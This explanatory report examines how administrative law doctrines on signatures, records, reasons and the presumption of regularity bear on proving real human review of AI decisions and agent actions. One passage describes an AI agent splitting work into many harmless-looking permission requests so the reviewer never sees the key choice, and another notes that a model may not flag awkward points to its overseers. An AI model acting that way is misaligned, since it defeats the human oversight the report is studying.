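# What Administrative Law Teaches About Proving Meaningful Human Review of AI Actions

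## The problem of proving that a person reviewed a decision

Many laws and company policies require human review, which means that a person, the reviewer, must check and approve what an AI system decides or does, either before or after it takes effect. The usual record of this review is a signature or a click. Administrative law, which governs how public agencies make decisions, has dealt with a version of the problem of proving review since the 1930s, when American courts began hearing complaints that the official who signed a decision had not really made it.

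Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI system to read case files and pick out people who no longer seem to qualify. The system recommends ending one woman's payment and drafts three paragraphs of reasons. An official opens the case, clicks "approve", and the payment stops. A year later, the woman's lawyer asks whether anyone reviewed the decision. The agency will have the official's login and the time of the click. It may also have the file as it stood that day, the drafted reasons, and the number of seconds the case was open. These records could look exactly the same whether the official read quickly and agreed or clicked without reading a word.

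In *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, Conticelli (2026) compares two hypothetical cases, a fully automated welfare decision and a semi-automated licensing procedure, and argues that automation can weaken three protections: a hearing for the person affected, a proper statement of reasons, and real supervision by a human.

A real case arose in Australia, though it involved ordinary automation rather than AI. Under the country's Targeted Compliance Framework, job seekers who repeatedly miss appointments or other compulsory tasks can lose their income support. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that an official decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official found none and recorded the failure, the computer system automatically cancelled the payment. In April 2022 Parliament changed the law to say that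 the government "may" cancel payments, rather than "must". Officials then also had to decide whether cancellation was the right response to each person's failure. But nobody changed the software or the procedures, and officials never considered that question. The system unlawfully cancelled payments to 964 people before the head of the department paused cancellations in July 2024.

The repair has been slow. In August 2026 the department was still posting updates to its page *Assuring the integrity of the Targeted Compliance Framework* on its work to return the scheme to lawful administration. The government has also announced $44 million, most of it for human decision-makers, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). Adding people may well help, but someone will still have to show later that those people considered the cases in front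 of them.

### Four things "human review" can mean

Part of the difficulty is that "a person reviewed this" can mean at least four different things:

1. The reviewer had the authority to decide.
2. The reviewer had the relevant material.
3. The reviewer thought about it.
4. The reviewer could have changed the result.

Authority is the easiest to prove. An appointment letter, a written delegation and a login are normally enough, and the Australian officials had all the authority they needed.

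It is a bit harder to prove that the reviewer considered the material. A computer log can establish that the file was attached to the case and even that someone opened it, but not that anyone took it in. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, faced this problem when it set out what belongs in the record of a new regulation. It recommended that a document count as "considered" only if it received "some minimum degree of attention", which excludes papers that staff merely came across while rummaging through a file drawer. In the benefits case, a long medical file one click behind the AI's summary may have received little more attention than those papers.

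An outsider can only infer a reviewer's thinking from evidence such as notes, questions and corrections. A reviewer may also consider some of the required questions and miss others. The Australian officials did think about each case, since they had to decide whether the excuse was a good one, but nobody considered the question Parliament had added. A note reading "an officer considered this matter" would have been true, but its reader would not have learned of that omission.

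Whether the reviewer could have changed the result depends mostly on the software and the office rules, so the evidence for it tends to be outside the case file. Any one of those 964 files might have looked orderly, and the agencies' own quality checks missed the error. Rules that only discourage a reviewer from changing the result also matter. The Center for Progressive Reform describes how US officials at the federal housing department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used SweetREX, an AI tool for cutting regulations. They presumed its recommendations were correct. Staff could disagree but had to justify it in writing, so agreeing was less work.

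Human review can fail in two ways, and proving each requires different evidence. Rubber-stamping means approving a recommendation without examining whether it is right, which an official may do even with full power to refuse. Pro forma review follows the required steps but could not realistically have changed the outcome, as when an official carefully studies a case whose result the system has already fixed.

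### What a court checks, and what it can do

Bell (2021) lists the principles behind American administrative law: agencies should judge people individually by announced criteria, regulations should bear some rational relation to their goals, and outsiders should be able to see and review decisions. Courts do part of this through judicial review, which checks whether an official decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one.

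The main American statute is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. Under it, courts set aside agency action that exceeds the agency's powers, skips a required procedure, or is "arbitrary" or "capricious". *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains that a court applying the last standard asks whether the agency examined the relevant data, weighed the relevant factors and gave a satisfactory explanation. The court may not substitute its own judgement for the agency's, so a judge who would have kept the woman's payment going may have to uphold the decision to end it.

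This restraint makes the human check inside the agency more important. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a Nevada programme that uses AI in benefit appeals. Experts feared that a hurried reviewer could rubber-stamp a mistaken ruling, which a court would then be unable to overturn because it cannot replace the appeal referee's judgement with its own.

When a court finds a defect, it seldom decides the matter itself. If the explanation was inadequate, it typically sends the decision back to the agency (a remand) or invalidates it. A court can also remand a decision but leave it in force in the meantime. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Adoption of Recommendations and Statement Regarding Administrative Practice and Procedure* (2013) offers guidance on this remedy. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review Under the Administrative Procedure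 Act (APA)* notes that if an agency unlawfully failed to act, the court can order it to act but cannot tell it how. The APA also does not authorise money damages. So the woman who wins her case may get only a new decision, and the agency may end her payment again with better reasons.

Four legal terms come up constantly in arguments about proof.

The administrative record is all the material an agency considered, directly or indirectly, in reaching a decision. Courts generally judge the decision on that record and do not gather new evidence. The agency assembles the record, and a lawyer with Justice Department experience said in the Harvard Gazette's *Voice of DOJ experience makes case for deference doctrine* (2025) that in ordinary cases "no one asks: 'Is this really the record?'"

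The duty of reasoned explanation requires an agency to state grounds that connect the facts to its decision. A bare conclusion is not enough. Courts consider only the grounds the agency gave and may not supply better ones.

Under the presumption of regularity, courts assume that officials did their duty properly unless a challenger shows otherwise with clear evidence. According to *When Government Gets It Right* (Kranz, 2025), the presumption covers the agency's process, the completeness of its record and the honesty of its stated reasons, but not whether the decision was reasonable or lawful. Until a challenger has clear evidence, courts usually will not let anyone question officials about their thinking.

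Under delegation, the office-holder named in a statute gives the power to decide to someone who acts on their behalf. Large benefit schemes depend on this, since no minister or department head could read every file. Australian social security law also lets the department head arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the department head's own.

The terms overlap in practice. Gavoor and Platt (2022) observe in *In Search of the Presumption of Regularity* that courts have extended the presumption from the completeness of a record to an official's authority to act. ArentFox Schiff's *Supreme Court Emphasizes That Threshold Questions Can Reshape Regulatory Litigation* infers from recent Supreme Court decisions that courts tend to address authority first, settling whether the proper decision-maker acted before they consider the record.

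The presumption of regularity has also weakened. Just Security's *What the Presumption of Regularity’s Erosion Means for Challenges to Executive Action* counts 90 cases, as of March 2026, in which courts expressed distrust of the federal government's factual claims. In *Trump v. Cook*, on the removal of a Federal Reserve governor, the Supreme Court repeated that judges are "not required to exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court’s Rejection of the “Presumption of Regularity”* interprets that as support for the sceptical lower courts.

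### How far AI output resembles staff work

An official who approves AI output is in much the same position as a busy official who signs decisions that junior colleagues researched and drafted. Courts accept that practice, and Kranz lists being able to rely on staff to manage long records as one benefit of the presumption. But Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, cite a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many agency cases, that an official who depends on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach the duty to consider public comments. The question of whether the person who signed learned enough to decide is nearly the same when a language model replaces the staff. The same court, writing about older computer methods, insisted that ultimate responsibility stays with the agency "rather than the computer".

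Still, the doctrine developed around human decisions. The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (2026) points out that scholars of arbitrary-and-capricious review have assumed human decision-makers, and in several places the reasoning depends on that assumption.

One problem is volume and speed. Ascher and Lewis discuss a plan proposed by the US DOGE Service, a Trump administration unit, to use AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations. It allowed 12 minutes for a person to review an AI-generated proposal and 0.01 seconds for each public comment, or 360,000 comments an hour. What became of the plan is unknown, and agencies may never work this way. But the figures suggest how little scrutiny "review" could involve once drafting takes almost no effort.

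The deeper problem may be how fluently language models write. Writing out reasons used to take effort, so a coherent page of them was decent evidence that someone had worked through the case. A language model can produce that page in seconds, and it will read about as well whether or not its facts are invented.

Human staff also complain, leak information and resign in protest. Kranz lists objections and resignations by career staff among the things that can persuade a court to look behind an agency's account. A model will not resign, and depending on its instructions, it may not flag an awkward point to the people above it.

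An official's reliance on AI is in one respect easier to check than reliance on a human assistant, because an agency can save every prompt and output, while a conversation with an assistant in a corridor leaves no trace. The law firm Sidley reports that a court relied heavily on such material in its ruling on cancelled humanities grants.

The analogy is weakest for private firms. The APA applies to each "authority of the Government of the United States", with some exceptions, so it does not require a bank or a software company to produce an administrative record or a reasoned explanation. The presumption of regularity does not protect such firms either. Their auditors may still use administrative law as a source of worked examples.

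### From decisions about people to actions by AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions, such as buying supplies, sending messages or changing a program's code. A firm may require an employee to approve some of these actions, and the four meanings of review apply here too. Suppose an engineer approves a code change of two thousand lines. Access settings show that the engineer had the authority to approve it. The engineer had the change and the test results, though perhaps no account of why the agent chose this design over another. It is as hard to tell whether the engineer thought about the change as it was in the benefits case. The power to alter the result depends on timing, because a reviewer can block a code change before it goes live but cannot recall an email after it is sent.

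Some of the protections around a benefits decision are missing when a person reviews an AI agent's actions. Someone who loses a benefit payment will notice and can complain, but there may be nobody who notices when an agent changes a configuration file, so a careless approval may be discovered only when something breaks. A court can send a benefits decision back, but money paid to a fraudulent supplier may be impossible to recover. Agents also split work into small steps. An agent might request thirty permissions in an hour, each harmless alone, so the reviewer never sees the important choice, such as moving customer data to a new supplier, as a single request.

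### Four answers

Lawyers disagree about how much the human's role should count. In Notice & Comment's *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between*, one contributor thinks courts will look at whether a rule is well reasoned on its face and will rarely examine how the agency used AI. Another calls the "human in the loop" an "impoverished way to think about what agencies owe the public".

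There are four main positions on how to prove that a person reviewed a decision. The first is that an authorised signature is enough, because whoever signs takes responsibility for the decision. The second is to judge the written reasons, no matter who or what drafted them. The third is to require evidence that the reviewer engaged with the particular case. The fourth is to test whether the whole system of people and software catches mistakes, instead of trying to prove review in any single case.

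## First position: an authorised signature is enough

The simplest proof of human review is an approval from someone authorised to give it. People who defend this position argue that once such a person has approved a decision, a court should assume they did the job properly and then ask whether the decision was lawful. They can argue this without believing that officials read every file. The woman in the benefits case could still argue that the agency misread her medical evidence or misapplied the statute, but she could not question the official on the witness stand about what they were thinking while the file was open.

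### Why courts trust signatures

Large organisations have to delegate, and English judges accepted this early. In *Local Government Board v. Arlidge* (1915), a man challenged a housing order partly because he was not told which officer had decided his appeal. He lost in the House of Lords, which held, as Kaplan recounts in *Interrogatories and the Administrative Process* (1949), that when Parliament gives a department a judicial task, it normally expects the department to follow its own procedures. The department must act in good faith and let people present their case, but it need not work like a court.

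The principle is usually named after *Carltona v. Commissioners of Works* (1943). A civil servant had signed the notice requisitioning a food company's factory during the war, and the company complained that the minister had never considered the matter. Lord Greene held in the Court of Appeal that the official's decision was legally the minister's, because no minister could personally attend to everything a department does. The minister answers to Parliament for the decision, and also for giving an important matter to someone too junior. Australia's High Court went some way in the same direction in *McQueen*, holding that even a minister who decides personally may rely on a departmental summary.

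Carltona has limits. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from internment in the 1970s, because a junior minister had made the detention order and Parliament had meant the Secretary of State to consider it personally. The principle also depends on some official having made the decision. It is much less clear whether Lord Greene's reasoning would cover an official who only clicked "approve" on a computer's decision.

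Judges also dislike asking what officials were thinking, because the questioning is intrusive and tends to produce poor evidence. Kaplan describes a customs case in which lawyers sent written questions to Andrew Mellon, the Treasury Secretary, about an order that an assistant had allegedly made in his place. Seven years had passed, so Mellon remembered the matter only in general terms, and the court did not expect more. A caseworker who approves a hundred AI recommendations a day would remember a single approval no better after seven weeks.

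Even a fresh memory may be little help. In 1907 the Supreme Court considered a case in which lawyers had cross-examined members of a state tax board, including the governor, about how they had reasoned when valuing some railroads. The Court called this "wholly improper" and compared the board to a jury. Lawful decisions often involve confused thinking, and a good cross-examiner can make almost anyone look careless. A Wisconsin court said in 1913 that no decision would ever be final if a member of the deciding body could undo it by later describing some mental slip, whether honestly, dishonestly or through bad memory.

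The remaining argument is that a signature makes a particular person responsible. If an AI agent pays a fraudulent supplier, the approval log shows which employee released the money. The firm can hold that employee to account without proving what they were thinking, and the employee knew this when approving the payment.

### The Morgan cases

The American rule came from a dispute over the fees that market agencies charged for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The dispute reached the Supreme Court four times between 1936 and 1941, and lawyers call the rulings Morgan I to IV.

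In June 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, signed an order reducing the maximum fees, which the statute allowed only after a "full hearing". The order included the words "careful consideration of the entire record", but the agencies filed fifty lawsuits alleging that Wallace had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and knew only what his staff had told him in private. The trial court struck out these allegations, so the agencies had no chance to prove them.

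The U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936), or Morgan I, gave them that chance. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that an official's own account of the procedure could not be conclusive, since otherwise the conditions in the statute could be "set at naught by mere assertion". The case is famous for his sentence "The one who decides must hear." By "hear" he meant consider and appraise the evidence, which staff could sift and analyse for the Secretary. The Court held that the order would be invalid if an assistant had considered the evidence and Wallace had not. If the law allowed Wallace to delegate the decision, which the justices left open, the assistant would have to make the order as well as hear the case.

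So in 1936 a signature was not enough. Wallace had to testify, and was candid. The evidence ran to about 10,000 pages of transcript and more than 1,000 pages of statistics, gathered before he took office. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1938), or Morgan II, records that he "dipped into it from time to time to get its drift". He took the agencies' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument home and read them. His staff had drafted 180 findings, which he discussed with them and accepted, apart from some changes to the rates. He described the result as "my own independent reactions to the findings" of his staff.

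A conscientious official today might work in much the same way with 180 findings drafted by a language model. The two sides disagreed about what the edits proved. The government cited Wallace's changes to three of the most important rates as evidence of independent judgement. The agencies answered that he could have filled in an entirely blank schedule without weighing any evidence.

The justices did not settle that argument. They assumed that Wallace understood the evidence well enough, and they agreed with the government that courts should not probe his mental processes if he had given the hearing the law required. They struck down the order because he had not given that hearing. The staff who wrote the findings had also acted as the prosecution and had discussed the findings with Wallace in private, and the agencies did not see the findings until the final order arrived. A month later,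 when the justices refused to rehear the case, they gave a reason closer to Morgan I, which was that Wallace had not made the necessary findings based on his own consideration of the evidence. It is therefore hard to say how much of the 1938 ruling was about Wallace's reading of the evidence and how much was about fairness to the agencies.

By then the trial court was holding more than half a million dollars in disputed fees. In Morgan III (1939) the Supreme Court told the trial court to keep the money until the Secretary had set reasonable rates for the years in question. Wallace set them at the level of his original order. The agencies objected when the government asked the trial court to distribute the money on that basis. The court let the agencies depose Wallace and question him at trial about how he had studied the record and what he had discussed with his staff.

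In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), or Morgan IV, the U.S. Supreme Court held that none of this questioning should have happened. It upheld the order, so after eleven years of litigation the rates were back where they started. Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that nobody may question a judge this way, because doing so would destroy judicial responsibility, and that administrators deserve the same respect.

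Morgan IV did not overrule Morgan I, so an official who must decide on the evidence still has a duty to consider it. But the agencies had learned about Wallace's reading and his private meetings largely by questioning him, and later challengers could no longer question officials this way. They could prove a breach only with evidence from elsewhere, such as a memo or an unguarded public remark. Kaplan quotes the administrative law scholar Walter Gellhorn as saying that Morgan IV "put at rest" the question of whether courts should probe an administrator's mind.

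The comparison with judges is not very convincing. Kaplan also quotes a critic, Mendelson, who complained that the Court had created the problem in Morgan I by comparing administrators to judges, then used the same comparison to get rid of it in Morgan IV. A judge normally hears both sides in open court. Hughes observed in 1938 that an appeal court would not hesitate to throw out a judgment if the trial judge had privately worked out the findings with one side's lawyer. It seems fair to expect an agency that wants a judge's immunity from questioning to follow something like a judge's procedure.

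Some state courts were more willing to examine whether officials had considered the evidence. Kaplan cites a 1939 Wisconsin decision in a workers' compensation case that allowed evidence on whether the commission had considered the testimony, and required every commissioner to review the record. A New York court required the same of every member of the state liquor authority. Kaplan favoured the federal rule and called state law "confusing". But these decisions at least suggest that a court can ask whether officials looked at the evidence without asking what they thought of it.

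### Overton Park and the new commissioner

In *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), thirty years after Morgan IV, the U.S. Supreme Court decided how far a court can inquire when an official has approved something without giving reasons. The case concerned a six-lane highway through a 342-acre park in Memphis. Federal law allowed the Secretary of Transportation to fund the highway only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative. The Secretary approved the route without any findings, and local residents argued that he had simply relied on the Memphis City Council instead of deciding independently, which this report calls rubber-stamping.

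The government responded with affidavits, written for the lawsuit, stating that the Secretary had decided for himself. The lower courts accepted them and refused to let the residents question a former highway official. The Supreme Court reversed. It agreed that the Secretary's decision was entitled to a presumption of regularity, but said that presumption was "not to shield his action from a thorough, probing, in-depth review". The Court found that the affidavits were post hoc rationalisations, or justifications produced after the decision. It required the trial court to review the full administrative record that was before the Secretary when he decided.

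The Court also said that officials who made formal findings at the time of a decision can be questioned about their reasoning only after "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". Where there are no such findings, as in the Memphis case, questioning the officials may be the only way to review the decision effectively. The trial court can instead accept a new written explanation, as long as it reads that explanation critically.

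On remand, the trial court found that the Secretary had not properly made the required determination and sent the matter back to him. He then declined to approve the route, and the highway through the park was never built. Challengers to an unexplained approval can hardly hope for a better outcome.

Officials have since had a good reason to write findings when they decide, because findings make it much harder for anyone to question the officials later. An agency that had a language model draft its findings would get the same protection, whether or not an official had read them.

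Challengers rarely make the required strong showing of bad faith. In 2018, the Supreme Court blocked a trial judge's order for Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross to be deposed about his decision to add a citizenship question to the census. The following year, the Court rejected his stated reason as contrived.

A 1974 case shows how little time an official may need to review a rule. In *National Nutritional Foods Association v. FDA*, the challengers attacked complex federal rules on vitamin and mineral supplements. The hearings had produced tens of thousands of pages, and the new commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration, Alexander Schmidt, had been in office for about two weeks when the agency published the final rules. The challengers wanted to question him because he could hardly have mastered that record. Judge Henry Friendly, writing for the federal appeals court in New York, refused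 to allow it. It would be enough if Schmidt had considered his staff's summaries of the objections and the answers to them, and discussed them with the staff. Friendly saw no reason he could not have done so in the time available.

Friendly asked whether adequate consideration was possible and did not require evidence that it had taken place. That test is easy to meet, but an official who approved four hundred benefit terminations in an hour, at nine seconds each, might well fail it. The ruling also left the rules themselves open to challenge, and when the same court considered their substance later that year, it found fault with parts of them.

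### A tax rule that requires only a sign-off

A rule in US tax law comes close to a pure test of this position. Under section 6751(b) of the Internal Revenue Code, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may not impose most penalties unless the immediate supervisor of the employee who proposed the penalty has "personally approved (in writing)" that proposal. Congress added the rule in 1998, partly out of concern that IRS staff were threatening penalties as a bargaining tactic.

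The US Tax Court has repeatedly rejected taxpayers' argument that a supervisor's approval of a penalty should not count if the supervisor barely looked at the case. In *Belair Woods v. Commissioner* (2020), a dispute over a partnership's tax deduction, the court declined to examine how thoroughly the supervisor had reviewed the penalty. A signed approval form from the right person is normally enough.

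Most of the litigation has instead been about when the supervisor must approve the penalty. In *Chai v. Commissioner* (2017), a federal appeals court held that the supervisor must do so before the IRS sends the formal notice that lets the taxpayer go to the Tax Court. Other appeals courts read the statute as allowing a later approval. Treasury regulations issued in December 2024 set deadlines for the various kinds of penalty. Under these regulations, the supervisor can approve a penalty in any form of writing, including electronic, and does not have to explain what they examined.

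This rule has advantages. Both sides can check compliance from a few documents, nobody has to testify about their thoughts, and the IRS has lost many penalties because an approval was missing or late. A missing approval is strong evidence that the required review did not happen, but a signed one is weak evidence that it did. The agency has every incentive to get the form signed on time, but no legal incentive to have the supervisor read the file. We can learn almost nothing from the cases about whether supervisors stop the unjustified penalties that worried Congress.

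The rule also has an exception for penalties "automatically calculated through electronic means". In *Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019), the Tax Court held that a penalty calculated by IRS software with no human involvement needed no supervisor's approval. Under the 2024 regulations, the exception stops applying if the taxpayer contests the proposed penalty and an employee considers the response. The exception makes some sense, because software applying fixed arithmetic isn't bargaining with the taxpayer. But a taxpayer who never replies may get a penalty that no human has considered, and legislators who copied this exception for AI systems would remove the human check from the cases where it may matter most.

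### Does responsibility make signers careful?

The main objection to relying on signatures is that they take almost no effort to give. American mortgage companies provided an extreme example in the years after the 2008 financial crisis. To foreclose on a home, they often had to file a sworn statement from an employee with personal knowledge of the loan. One employee at GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed roughly 10,000 foreclosure documents a month without checking the facts in them. The practice became known as robo-signing. In 2012 five large mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement over this and other abuses.

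Defenders of the signature can reply that the mortgage companies did pay in the end, and that people sign more carefully when they expect consequences. American law is meant to create that expectation for company accounts. Since 2002, chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies have had to certify their financial reports, and anyone who wilfully certifies a false one can face up to twenty years in prison. Many companies responded by having lower-level managers certify their own parts first. Penalties that severe probably do make some people read more before they sign.

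The reply works only if someone discovers the carelessness and the signer then suffers for it. If one in a hundred AI recommendations is wrong, and one in ten of those errors is traced to the person who approved it, a reviewer who reads nothing will be caught about once in every thousand approvals. If careful reading takes ten minutes a case, that reviewer saves more than 160 hours of work for each time they are caught. A reprimand will not outweigh that saving, though the threat of prison might. Public officials usually face even less than a reprimand, because a court that finds a decision unlawful will typically just send it back to the agency.

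The arguments for trusting signatures also conflict here. Lawyers for homeowners exposed robo-signing by questioning the people who signed. Morgan IV largely spares public officials that kind of intrusive questioning, which makes it less likely that anyone will find out they were careless. An agency could compensate with internal audits, but then it would be relying on the audits, and the signature would only identify whom the auditors should question.

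A signature may not even show that the named official signed. In the litigation over cancelled humanities grants, other people had placed the responsible official's signature on the termination letters. The rule against probing officials' minds should not prevent an inquiry into who applied a signature. Kaplan distinguished between asking officials about their deliberations, which courts generally forbid, and asking staff whether an official record is authentic, which courts allow. A challenger or an auditor can therefore ask who clicked "approve", from which account, and whether a script did it.

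### The presumption of regularity in 2025 and 2026

American courts trust signatures partly because of the presumption of regularity, and since early 2025 many federal judges have been less willing to apply it. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) tracks three categories of cases. Between September and November 2025, cases in which courts distrusted the government's information or representations rose from more than 35 to more than 60, cases involving failure to comply with court orders rose from 16 to 26, and cases with findings of arbitrary conduct rose from 52 to 68.

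In *Federal Judges Chastise Trump’s Justice Department for “Unlawful,” “Unethical” and “Unseemly” Conduct*, McSwane, Rebala and Astudillo (2026) reviewed hundreds of cases in which judges had criticised government lawyers. They counted more than 40 in which judges explicitly mentioned the presumption. Former judges, lawyers and scholars told them it had rarely come up in federal courtrooms before 2025. President Trump appointed some of the critical judges, including one in Rhode Island who found that Justice Department lawyers had withheld information and misrepresented facts while investigating a hospital's care of transgender children.

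Jordan Ascher writes in Just Security that courts have become more willing either to set the presumption aside or to find that the challenger has rebutted it. These differ because a judge who finds the presumption rebutted still starts by trusting the government, and changes course because of evidence in the particular case. In April 2025, for instance, Judge Paul Friedman in Washington considered an order that stripped many federal employees of union rights on national security grounds. He found clear evidence of other motives, including a fact sheet in which the White House complained about unions' hostility to the president's agenda. An appeals court paused his ruling the next month, mainly because it thought the union had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm.

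A judge who sets the presumption aside, usually because of how the government has behaved, gives the government no initial advantage. Judge Paula Xinis came close to doing so in July 2025, when she told government lawyers at a hearing that they had destroyed the presumption. The case concerned Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom the government had wrongly deported to El Salvador.

The totals support only limited conclusions. Nobody has published a count of the cases in which judges applied the presumption as usual, so there is no rate to compare with earlier years. Many of the disputes also concern what government lawyers told a court or the real motive for a high-profile policy, and few are about whether an official read a file. The totals would therefore be of little help to the woman whose benefits stopped if she cited them against her caseworker.

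Even so, judges seem to be treating the presumption as something an institution can lose. In the abstract of a forthcoming article, posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Miller on the Presumption of Regularity During Regime Change* (2026), Darrell Miller complains of a gutted civil service and the loss of barriers between the White House and the Justice Department. An intact civil service and those barriers were among the internal checks that made it reasonable to assume a signed decision had gone through a proper process. An agency that replaces experienced staff with an AI system and leaves one person to approve its output removes some of the same checks, even if it acts in good faith.

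Reason's *Courts say the Trump administration is shredding the 'presumption of regularity.'* (2026) goes further and argues that the government never deserved the extra trust. That seems too strong for the millions of routine decisions that nobody has grounds to doubt, since courts could not demand proof of careful reading in every one. The argument is more persuasive for AI-assisted approvals, which have no long record of reliability. A judge who presumes that a caseworker read the file relies on general experience of how caseworkers behave, and there is much less experience of how they behave when the file comes with a finished decision.

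## Second position: judge the written reasons

People who hold the second position would start with the decision letter, because a court can read it even when it cannot tell whether a caseworker read the file. If the reasons given at the time deal with the evidence and answer the main objections, they think it matters little whether an official, a junior colleague or a language model drafted them. If the reasons are bad, hours of honest reading by the official will not make up for them.

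The woman whose benefits stopped never saw the official at work, but she has the letter. She can compare its account of her medical evidence with the evidence itself. A judge can do the same without putting anyone on the witness stand.

### How American courts test reasons

The American rule began with a dispute over shares in a utility holding company. In the late 1930s the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, was considering their plans to reorganise it. The SEC found no fraud, but it refused to let the managers convert those shares into stock in the new company, although other shareholders could convert theirs. It said it was applying principles that courts had already set for people in positions of trust.

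In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), Justice Frankfurter, who had written Morgan IV two years earlier, found that courts had laid down no such rule. The SEC offered a better argument, based on its long experience of how managers can manipulate a reorganisation. Frankfurter would not uphold the order on that basis, because the SEC had not relied on it when it made the order. The SEC reconsidered, reached the same result and this time explained it from experience. In 1947 the Court upheld the new order against the managers.

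Only agencies must defend their decisions in court on the reasons they originally gave. As *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* notes, courts regularly uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never mentioned, and an appeal court may affirm a trial judge who reached the right result for the wrong reason.

Both sides of the argument about AI can use *Chenery*. If an official adopts a model's draft at the time of the decision, the draft becomes the agency's stated ground, and nothing in the ruling depends on who wrote it. But Frankfurter refused to supply a better ground because a court's judgement cannot replace one that only the agency may make and has not made. If nobody at the agency weighed the matter, a challenger could argue that a model's judgement cannot replace the agency's either.

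Forty years later, the U.S. Supreme Court explained what makes an agency's reasons adequate in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). The case concerned a 1977 safety standard that required carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts. The federal road safety agency had expected airbags in 60 per cent of new cars. By 1981, manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 per cent, and owners could easily detach most of those belts permanently. The agency concluded that the standard would cost about $1 billion and might save few lives, so it dropped the entire standard.

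That sounds sensible until one asks why the agency did not simply require airbags, which it still regarded as effective. It had never considered doing so, and all nine justices agreed that this was a fatal gap. The Court said a rule would normally be arbitrary in any of four situations:

1. The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
2. It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.
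3. Its explanation runs counter to the evidence it had.
4. Its explanation is so implausible that neither a difference of view nor expertise could account for it.

A judge can usually detect the last three by comparing the explanation with the record, without knowing who wrote it. The first is harder to detect when an agency has relied on AI. The Regulatory Review notes that an official cannot know exactly which factors affected a model's output, and that models learn partly from online forums full of material no official could lawfully use. The official might adopt a recommendation that depends on a forbidden factor and sign an explanation that gives only lawful reasons.

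In 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, ended DACA, a programme that gave about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children protection from deportation and permission to work. Her only reason was that the programme was unlawful. When a trial court found her explanation inadequate, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a memo defending the decision and adding policy reasons. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to consider the added reasons because they came nine months after the decision. It did not matter that they came from the Secretary rather than a lawyer, since "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". An agency may elaborate on its original reasons or make a new decision, but it may not attach new reasons to the old decision.

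Duke's own memo failed for much the same reason as the airbag decision. The legal objection was to the work permits and benefits, but Duke never considered withdrawing those while keeping the protection from deportation. She also ignored how much people had come to rely on the programme.

Language models make the timing rule more important. Anyone can ask a model why an agency stopped a payment last year and get a fluent answer that nobody had in mind at the time. Under *Regents*, even a good answer of this kind cannot justify the old decision.

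So far a judge could do nearly all of this by reading the explanation alongside the record. The U.S. Supreme Court went further in the census case, *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Ross said he was adding a citizenship question because the Justice Department wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Court found that explanation adequate on the evidence. But the record came to include more than 12,000 pages of internal papers, which showed that Ross had started work on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that voting rights had anything to do with it. His policy director did not know why he wanted it and saw his own task as finding "the best rationale". Commerce staff tried two other offices before the Justice Department agreed to make the request, and they contributed heavily to the request letter.

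The Court sent the decision back because the only stated reason seemed contrived, and the law requires "genuine justifications". Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate explanation. He feared that opponents of every major policy would now accuse the agency of insincerity.

An official who has already decided, for reasons nobody wants to write down, can now prompt an AI to "find the best rationale" and get a defence without involving any staff. The Court allows officials to take office with firm preferences, ask staff to build a legal case for them, and have unstated motives alongside the stated one. Their decision is open to challenge when the stated reason played no real part in it, but a challenger can rarely show that from the explanation alone. In an AI case, the prompts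 might show it, if the agency kept them.

### Answering the person's own arguments

Canadian law is more useful for a decision about one person than the airbag and census cases, which were about national policies. The leading case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019). Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to parents who turned out to be Russian spies living under false names. The Registrar of Citizenship cancelled his citizenship certificate under an exception for children of foreign government employees. Vavilov had argued that the exception covered only families with diplomatic immunity, which his parents never had. The Registrar's reasons came largely from an analyst's report and did not answer most of Vavilov's points.

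The Court found the decision unreasonable because the reasons did not answer the central arguments. It did not object to someone else having drafted them. It described reasons as the main way for decision-makers to show that they have actually listened, and said that failing to deal with a key argument may raise doubts about whether they were alert to the case. Decision-makers need not answer every point, and judges should not hunt line by line for mistakes. But the more severe the consequences for the person, the more decision-makers must explain in their reasons.

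Suppose the woman had told the benefits agency that her condition comes and goes, and that the assessor had seen her on a good day. If the official summarised this argument in the decision letter and then just stated that she did not qualify, the decision would probably fail under *Vavilov*. The official would have to explain why the good day was representative, or why it made no difference.

A language model could draft that explanation, perhaps more dependably than a caseworker with forty other files to finish. This seems to be the best argument for the second position, because many people who now get a form letter might get real answers instead. But using a model this way also weakens the Canadian court's assumption, because an answer to her argument would no longer show that any official had listened to it.

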